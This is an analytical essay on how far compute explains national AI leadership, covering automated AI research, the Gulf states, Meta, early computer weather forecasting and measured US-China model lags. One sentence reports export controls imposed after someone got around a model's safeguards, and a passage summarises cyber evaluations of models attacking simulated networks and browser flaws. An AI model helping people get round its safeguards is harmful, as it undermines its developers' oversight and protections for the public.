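AI can't yet fully replace researchers, but it is quickly getting closer. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure. According to the newsletter LifeArchitect.ai, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on its own.

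METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. They have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people on the same tests. A program can check the answers to those tasks, which makes them easier to automate than deciding what to study, although METR also saw models improve on tasks that are hard to score.

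People have expected choosing what to do next to be the last part of research that AI takes over. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic argues, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, that even if Claude never develops good judgement, people could spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets its direction. If that fraction is 5% and researchers do nothing else, each can direct 20 times as much work as before, so a country with 50 excellent researchers could do what used to take 1,000. It would still have to find 50 people with good judgement, which is the hardest skill to hire for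 or teach.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as many complementary tasks, so even a huge surplus of AI labour on some can't make up for a shortage of people on the rest. More efficient AI does more research per chip, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A country with few experts would therefore benefit more from more capable AI than from more efficient AI.

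Experiment compute would still be a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate bottleneck from the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, and a country has to divide its chips between the two. With a σ of 0.5, equal weights and equal costs, the best division is half and half. A country that used 90% of its chips to run AI researchers would get about 36% as much research done as it would with an even split, because most of the AI researchers would be waiting for experiments.

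Whitfill and Wu calculate that if AI researchers and experiments are complements, better software alone can produce ever-faster progress only if new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Ho adds that methods that work best at scale could slow automated research unless training compute keeps growing, though he thinks AI researchers might find ways around this. Either way, a country with many chips would have a large advantage over a country with many experts and few chips.

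### Dividing the work among AI researchers

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that most economic models overstate what a huge number of AI researchers could achieve. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, starts from the fact that two factories make twice as many goods as one, while two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, have the researchers do them at the same time and combine the results. In Trammell's model,

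effective research = min(research inputs, parallelisation technology)

Parallelisation technology is anything that lets many researchers work at once without duplicating or obstructing one another's work. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents.

Trammell identifies two reasons why AI research can't be divided without limit. The first is that experiments take time, since many steps in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. The second is that a million AI researchers have to coordinate by making different plans and learning from each other's results, and copies of one model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein could have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein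 and one Niels Bohr, who thought differently.

The effect of automating research depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If it falls behind that number but still improves faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which of these is realistic. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and recording when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

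Such a ceiling would make the number of chips less decisive. If developers can make good use of only 100,000 AI researchers at once, a country with enough chips for a million gets no more research from its AI researchers than a country with enough for 200,000, though it can still run more experiments. A country with many slow chips would be at a disadvantage that buying more of them wouldn't fix. China could face this problem if it has to rely on Huawei's chips, since each has a much lower rated speed than Nvidia's.

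The Gulf states have money for chips but few experts. Stanford HAI counts about 3,090 leading AI authors and inventors in the United Arab Emirates and 3,430 in Saudi Arabia, compared with 220,520 in the United States. To automate their research, the Gulf states would need a model capable of doing it. American companies own the best models, and the US government has already used export controls on one of them.

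Open-weight models give such countries an alternative that nobody can withdraw once a country has downloaded it. If open models' lag of about four months also applies to research tasks and METR's doubling time is right, an open model can handle tasks slightly less than half as long as the leader's public model can. Leading developers can use stronger models internally before releasing them, so the AI they use for research may be further ahead.

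## How companies and governments turn resources into models

A country that has chips, data and researchers still needs companies or governments to bring them together. They must decide that the country should build an advanced model, gather scattered chips into one project, pay for years of losses, admit foreign experts, and approve the buildings and power lines.

Chips need to be gathered because a large training run requires them to work closely together. Suppose a run takes 20,000 chips 100 days. If a country had 100,000 of these chips, but split them evenly among 100 data centres that couldn't work together, each data centre would need about five and a half years to do the same run. China has had a version of this problem. After ChatGPT came out, its companies and local governments, many with little experience in AI, built hundreds of AI data centres. MIT Technology Review reported in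 March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle.

AI companies also need investors who will accept losses. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to CNBC. Epoch AI names research costs as the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, according to figures cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Those totals leave out state funding, which matters more in China.

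### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and access to American chips, but most of the compute they have announced doesn't exist yet. This makes them a weaker test of whether compute is sufficient than they seem from the headlines.

The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion.

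Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI counted no working compute at the site. It expected 200 megawatts (equivalent to about 253,000 H100s) in December and the full gigawatt (about 2 million H100s) in January 2028. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, but Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and that commissioning is starting. When the site opens, it will have only about 15% as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

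War has complicated the later phases. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread the rest of the campus across the country, with air defences and some underground sites.

American law still determines how many chips the UAE can buy. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that G42 can import advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Its executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, which one analyst interprets as a way to keep that access. Stargate UAE will be in the UAE and will probably belong to an Emirati company, but an American company will use its computing power.

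The UAE does train its own models, though on much smaller clusters. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then the largest open-weight model, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth or a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out the same year.

The newest Emirati flagship took less compute than Falcon. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23.6 billion of them for each token, and it learned from 17 trillion tokens before post-training. The training compute was therefore roughly

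6 × (2.36 × 10¹⁰) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or a two-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could do that in a week, and the first buildings of Stargate UAE could do it in less than seven hours.

K2-Horizon performs well for its size. Its developers report that it came first or second on most programming and agent tests against four recent open-weight models, though it did worse on expert-level science. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the model scored 47 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, 30 points more than its predecessor.

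The project also shows what a small country can do without much data of its own. The developers generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. On 40 occasions they had to rewind the flagship's pretraining by more than 250 steps, and they wrote software that detected sudden jumps in the loss and restarted the run from an earlier copy. Other developers have built on the K2-Horizon models. *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic family that starts from them, scores 9 to 35 points higher than they do on Arabic tests.

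The UAE has a competent developer, but that developer has nothing like a frontier cluster. The university recruited its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon and opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2025, so it has found a way to hire foreign experts. The developer seems to lack computing power mainly because American rules limit how many chips the country gets, OpenAI will use the biggest cluster, and that cluster is only now nearing completion. The UAE may not be trying to make up the shortfall. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive links the campus to a possible business exporting AI services.

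Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its sovereign wealth fund created the AI company Humain in May 2025, and Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. By early 2026 the whole kingdom had 467 megawatts of data centres of all kinds. Humain's borrowing shows how slowly money becomes compute. In November 2026 it borrowed up to $667 million from a state fund, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). About $293 million pays for chips drawing 25 megawatts, and the other $373 million for substations and power lines that could one day supply a gigawatt.

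Foreign customers will use many of the Saudi chips too. Humain plans to add 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, which it estimates at about 27,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). An unnamed American customer will get 50 of those megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, a planned city on the Red Sea, is Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026).

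Humain's own model, ALLaM, specialises in Arabic, and its developers built several early versions on Meta's Llama 2 instead of training them from scratch. No single cause explains why Saudi Arabia has no frontier model. It lacks the licence exemption that the UAE obtained, has few experts and has had only 18 months to build.

Neither Gulf state has yet had enough compute of its own to test the sufficiency claim, so they don't refute it. They show why counting chips by location can mislead. In 2028 the UAE could host as much compute as China had at the end of 2025, while its own developers train on a small fraction of it.

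### Meta

Meta is a better test because it had plenty of compute, owned it outright and still fell behind. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company would have the equivalent of almost 600,000 H100s by the end of that year. Yet the two Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 disappointed many developers. A version of one model that Meta had tuned for conversation came second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but the version the public could download came 32nd.

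Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model in the family. Meta said the model used 288 billion parameters per token and had more than 30 trillion tokens of training data. If Meta completed the training run, it used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. A shortage of training compute is therefore a poor explanation for why the model wasn't released.

In a July 2025 article, SemiAnalysis blamed technical mistakes and management at Meta. It reported that Meta divided long texts into blocks in a way that made the model worse at reasoning across them, and that Meta changed its data collection and its method of assigning tokens to parts of the network during the training run. It also reported that researchers disagreed about which approach to pursue, and that nobody with enough authority and experience settled the question. This account relies on unnamed sources, but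 Meta's response to the model's problems fits it. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division. It then offered researchers at competing companies very large pay packages.

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about a year after Llama 4 (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*). It released an improved version in July and Muse Wonder in October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the October release as a frontier model with state-of-the-art results on personal and professional tasks, though GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead Epoch AI's index. Still, Meta appears to have made up most of the shortfall in about eighteen months. It also kept adding compute. Its Prometheus site, at 676 megawatts, is the fourth-largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of.

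Meta's recovery partly supports the sufficiency claim, because its chips and very profitable advertising business allowed it to try again after failing. But the recovery also depended on hiring experienced researchers, many of whom worked a short drive away at OpenAI, Google and Apple. A government whose only national project failed in the same way would have much more trouble finding replacements.

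### How the United States gained and lost a lead in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters were among the first to compete for large computers. A team including the mathematician John von Neumann made the first computer forecasts on ENIAC, an American military machine, and published them in 1950. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce. The method was public, so other countries could use it once they had computers and people who understood it.

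In *The First Compute Arms Race*, Charles Yang lists when each of five countries first acquired a computer for weather forecasting, and when it began to make routine forecasts with one:

| Country | First dedicated computer | First routine computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |

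Four of the five weather services started computer forecasting in the year they got their computer. This timing is weaker evidence that computing power decides the outcome than it appears, because a weather service buys a computer after deciding to use one, and the purchase dates partly reflect that decision. In Canada, the leaders of the weather service didn't believe in computer forecasting, and one research director, Michael Kwizak, spent years persuading them to pay for it.

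American leaders committed early to computer weather forecasting. In 1953, the heads of the civilian, air force and navy weather services agreed to form a joint unit with equal staff from each. They also chose to issue daily computer forecasts from the start, although the early ones were poor. This forced the unit to solve practical problems such as feeding in weather observations automatically. By 1960, its forecasts were starting to beat human forecasts. The United States also had IBM, whose early customers included the weather service, and the country attracted foreign scientists. Almost a dozen of the students whom Shigekata Syono had trained in Tokyo moved to American universities because Japan had little money for computers or jobs.

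Sweden still started routine weather forecasting by computer first. When American officials signalled in 1948 that they would tightly control computer exports, a Swedish state board built its own machines, drawing heavily on von Neumann's design. One of them, BESK, was briefly the fastest in the world. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby returned from the United States and recruited former colleagues. The Swedish weather office thought the method too experimental, so he persuaded the air force to pay for it.

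A shortage of compute, and not only poor use of it, may explain why Britain's Met Office had a computer for six years before it issued routine forecasts. Its first machine was about 40 times slower than the IBM computer that Japan bought the same year, partly because Britain wanted to support its own computer makers. The head of the forecasting programme also preferred a more demanding model of the atmosphere. In 1965 the Met Office got a faster computer and a new director, John Mason, who overruled staff who wanted to wait another 6 to 12 months. Both changes came in the same year, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

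The United States later lost its lead in weather forecasting to Europe, even though American companies still dominated computing. European countries pooled their money in a joint forecasting centre, which opened in the 1970s, and three of its senior founders had started their careers in Rossby's project. Yang puts the European centre's supercomputer at 30 petaflops and the one at NOAA, the American weather agency, at 8. NOAA gave a figure of 14.5 petaflops for each of its two main machines in 2023, so the difference may be closer to twofold. Either way, American companies' huge purchases of computers didn't keep NOAA ahead, and the agency gets little from a cluster that belongs to OpenAI.

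### Building first and using widely

Sweden's early start in weather forecasting didn't make it a leading computing power, and in the end its computer industry couldn't compete with American companies such as IBM. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues more broadly in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, mainly by spreading it through the whole economy. In his view, inventing it first or dominating the industry that makes it matters less.

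Ding supports this with evidence from three industrial revolutions. In the second, around 1900, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the richest economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. American colleges had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, though other countries were at least as good at producing top scientists. In the third, Japan took the lead in several electronics industries in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because American businesses adopted computers more widely and American universities trained more software engineers.

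A widely used AI model can raise national productivity more than a better model that few businesses use. If the best model makes each business that uses it 30% more productive but is used in 10% of the economy, national productivity rises by 3%. If a weaker model makes each business 20% more productive and is used in 60% of the economy, national productivity rises by 12%.

Ding's argument is about who benefits from AI, so it can't be used to predict which country will build it first. It is still relevant to transformative AI, because the term refers to effects on society. A country could build the first AGI and still have its economy transformed later than another country's. The argument also rests on a few cases in which change was slow. If AI could do most of the work of engineers, a country would need fewer trained people to spread it. A developer that used AGI to speed up its own research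 might also gain a decisive lead before the rest of the economy had changed.

The Chinese government has put a lot of effort into getting AI adopted. Its "AI+" policy aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) argues that American chip controls encouraged this focus on adoption, since cheap open-weight models and China's electronics factories let China spread AI without the best chips. It also calls the policy's targets vague and hard to measure. Ding was more sceptical in "The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power" (2023), which found that China did much worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. Cheap models may have changed that, but the 2027 target is poor evidence of a change because it is only a goal.

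### State direction and competition

Governments can direct the development of AI as well as encourage its adoption. The best argument for state direction is that a state can concentrate resources. If the Chinese government had put all the country's AI chips into one project at the end of 2025, that project would have had about as much compute as OpenAI, but every other Chinese AI service would have had to shut down. A state can also fund projects that private investors avoid because they take decades, such as building a domestic chip industry.

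State money has already helped train the founders of some of China's leading AI developers. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The model had little lasting influence, but Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie led the project and Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin worked on it.

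The case for competition is that nobody knows in advance which method will work. Google had more money and computers than OpenAI, but the United States got GPT-3 because OpenAI believed in scaling. More recently, Meta lost about a year with Llama 4, which barely set the country back because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept improving their models. China benefited in the same way from DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. The government hadn't planned for it to lead.

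Officials who direct research can pick the wrong approach for everyone. From 1983 to 1993, the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative. The programme advanced computer hardware but fell far short of its main goal, machine intelligence, partly because it relied heavily on programs that followed rules written by experts. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and released the model late. The government may still gain in the long run if Huawei learned from the failure.

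Competition also has drawbacks. Five companies with equal compute can each do a training run only a fifth as large as they could together, and they each run many of the same experiments. The evidence so far suggests that competition is better for finding methods, while governments are more useful for supplying chips, electricity and trained people. The United States and China both rely on a mix of the two. The American government controls chip exports and negotiated the Gulf deals, while the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with one another for users and staff.

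### Deciding not to build

Enough compute would not make AGI inevitable, because those who had it could still choose not to build AGI. Companies and governments have started to make smaller choices of this kind.

In his November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continued. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

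Amodei wants the law to require more than this from every leading developer. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, tests by outsiders, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. When a new model is much stronger than the last, its developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself.

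Anthropic's own six-week delay will probably make little difference to the world. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. A small effect makes sense because Anthropic is still doing research and the other leading developers haven't stopped.

The usual objection to restraint is that if one developer waits, its rivals will continue. This is convincing for a single company, as the forecast shows, but weaker for a country whose government can stop all its developers at once. The American government has already shown that it can withhold a finished model. In June 2026, its export controls on Claude Fable 5 cut off every user, including Americans, because someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Preventing a training run is harder, but a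 government that can find the largest data centres could probably do it.

Other countries could keep developing AI during an American pause. If every American company paused for six weeks, the United States would still be ahead of the best open-weight models, which are Chinese and about four months behind. It would lose that lead in a two-year pause unless China also stopped. The shutdown of Fable 5 also had a drawback. Goujon and colleagues found that it made some businesses and governments more interested in open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

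The history of nuclear weapons shows that countries can go decades without building something they are able to build. Japan has reactors, skilled engineers and more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe, but has never built a bomb. Sweden worked towards one after the Second World War and gave up in the 1960s. Restraint is harder with AI because a better model brings in billions of dollars, while a bomb earns nothing. Japan could also hold back partly because the United States had promised to defend it. Inspectors can also measure plutonium more easily than they can check what a data centre is computing.

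There are some signs that the American and Chinese governments could agree on limits. Goujon and colleagues think that fear of AI-enabled hacking is pushing both towards common rules on who may use the strongest models. Those rules wouldn't stop anyone from building such models, and Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff in July 2026 that the company was still pursuing AGI.

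## How well compute explains the gap between the United States and China

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and its best models have been ahead for as long as anyone has compared them on a common scale. A rough test of the claim about compute is to calculate how far behind a sevenfold shortage should leave China, then compare that with the actual lag, which researchers have measured in several ways.

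### The delay that a shortage of compute predicts

Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both multiply theirs by G each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when its own growth has made up the ratio:

G^t = R, so t = ln R / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. As long as both grow at the same rate, the delay is the same for every level of capability.

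For China, R is about 7. Assume that compute grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported for the world's rated compute. If better methods contribute another factor of 3, G is 7.5 and

t = ln 7 / ln 7.5 = 1.95 / 2.01 ≈ 0.97 years,

or about 12 months. If better methods contribute a factor of 10, G is 25 and the delay is 0.60 years, or about 7 months. Faster progress shortens the delay because the follower makes up the same ratio sooner.

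Both inputs are uncertain. Anson Ho's range for software progress ran from 2 to 50 times a year, and R is closer to 14 if chips count towards the country of their owner. The formula then predicts these delays:

| Software progress per year | Delay if R = 7 | Delay if R = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14.5 months | 19.7 months |
| 3-fold | 11.6 months | 15.7 months |
| 10-fold | 7.3 months | 9.8 months |
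| 50-fold | 4.8 months | 6.6 months |

With some defensible choice of inputs, the formula fits any lag between 5 and 20 months, so comparing it with the measured lag is a weak test. A measured lag of one month or three years would count against the formula.

The calculation also assumes that both countries have equally good methods at any given time, and that the leading developers in each country get the same share of its compute. The second assumption is doubtful. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also points out that the leading American developers may soon use a much larger share of the world's compute than they do now. If their share doubled while that of Chinese developers stayed the same, R would double in practice. That would add 2.6 months to the delay if G is 25, and 4.1 months if G is 7.5.

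Another assumption is that G doesn't count anything twice. Some measured software progress comes from methods that only help in larger training runs. Multiplying software progress by the growth in compute counts part of that growth again, which makes G too high and the predicted delay too short.

Finally, the formula assumes equal growth. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G_L each year and the follower's by G_F, the lag after t years is

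ln R / ln G_L + t × (1 − ln G_F / ln G_L)

The first term is today's lag, and the second is zero when the growth rates are equal. Suppose methods improve tenfold a year in both countries, but compute grows 2.5-fold a year in the United States and only 1.5-fold in China. A 7-month lag would then lengthen by 1.9 months a year, reaching 13 months after three years. If China's compute stopped growing, the lag would lengthen by 3.4 months a year.

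When growth rates differ, the lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. In the same example, China's best model today is as good as the best American model of 7 months ago, but China will need almost 9 months to match today's best American model. Nearly all published lags are measured backward, because measuring forward requires a forecast.

The formula leaves out copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does its own research and also uses knowledge from the leader to close a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario and fitted the model to them, so the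 81% is not a measurement. But the example shows that a follower with a short lag may still be slow on its own.

### What researchers have measured

The longest record of the gap comes from Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models, then gives each model the score that best predicts all its results. Two models can therefore be compared even if they didn't take all the same tests.

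Converting a gap in scores into a lag in months takes some judgement, because the top score rises in jumps as new models are released. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 139 in January 2025. The best American score had risen from 137 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 143 with the full o1 in December. R1's lag was 130 days if measured from o1-mini, which it outscored, or 34 days if measured from o1, which it did not match.

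The US government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. It had tested the model on nine benchmarks in five subjects. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam, and assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

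p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each subject equal weight. On the resulting scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

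After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts thought the model could narrow the gap between the United States and China to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

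CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3 within a week, but only on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 was also tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. The agencies did not say how many months K3 lags, and their overall score for it rests on a single benchmark.

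In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag using two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, which was based on the few results then available.

By the latest figure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October, was about three months behind public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took its score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and found when a public closed model first reached that score. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first, 93 days before 3 December.

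| Model | Source and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI, capabilities index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own results | 2 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka, index for comparisons over time | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis's main index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
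| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, same index as for K3 | 3.1 months |

### Why the measurements disagree

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of tests matters. DeepSeek reported results that put the model level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. CAISI had committed itself to its own set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. These are some of its scores, in per cent:

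| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (not public) | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 nearly matched the leaders in mathematics and science but fell far behind on the rest. Kimi K2 Thinking showed much the same pattern in an earlier test, which CAISI reported in December 2025. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Every leading model now does well on the mathematics tests, so these tests can no longer show much of a gap. For this reason, Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of benchmarks can track the gap over several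 years.

*How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests systematically. For each of 17 benchmarks, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The results from mid-2024 onwards were basically the same when the analysis included only Chinese open models.

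The lag is probably longer on private tests because developers train on public tests or on very similar questions. If so, the private tests give a more accurate estimate, and the lag in ordinary work could be even longer. But some errors make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 on chips it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests.

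Testers disagree even on a single subject. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, the area where V4 did worst in CAISI's tests. Hacking tests may also become a poor guide to what Chinese developers can do. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

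The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was about 52 days behind when it became available to paying developers on 23 October. The same model was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

Gaps in benchmark scores can change even faster. At its launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in that index, which may explain part of the increase.

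All of these comparisons use released models. Anthropic's staff got a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. If the American frontier includes unreleased models, the published lags are too short. Chinese developers also have models they haven't released, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety tests, which might add another month to the real lag.

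### Export controls as an experiment

A clean test of compute would be to cut off the chip supply of one of two similar countries. The American export controls of October 2022 did something similar to China. If compute decides the gap, China's lag should have grown after that.

The gap between the United States and China has not clearly widened since US chip export controls began. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, more than two years after the controls started. It also found that the gap then grew, but newer figures for K3 and K3.1 Pro suggest that it has shrunk again.

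This is weak evidence against compute as an explanation, because the controls restricted China's supply much less than a full ban would have. Nvidia and AMD kept selling Chinese companies chips designed to comply with the rules (Epoch AI). Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, and Chinese companies could legally rent better chips abroad until November 2026. Chips also last for years, so a developer that bought plenty in 2022 could still train models on them in 2024.

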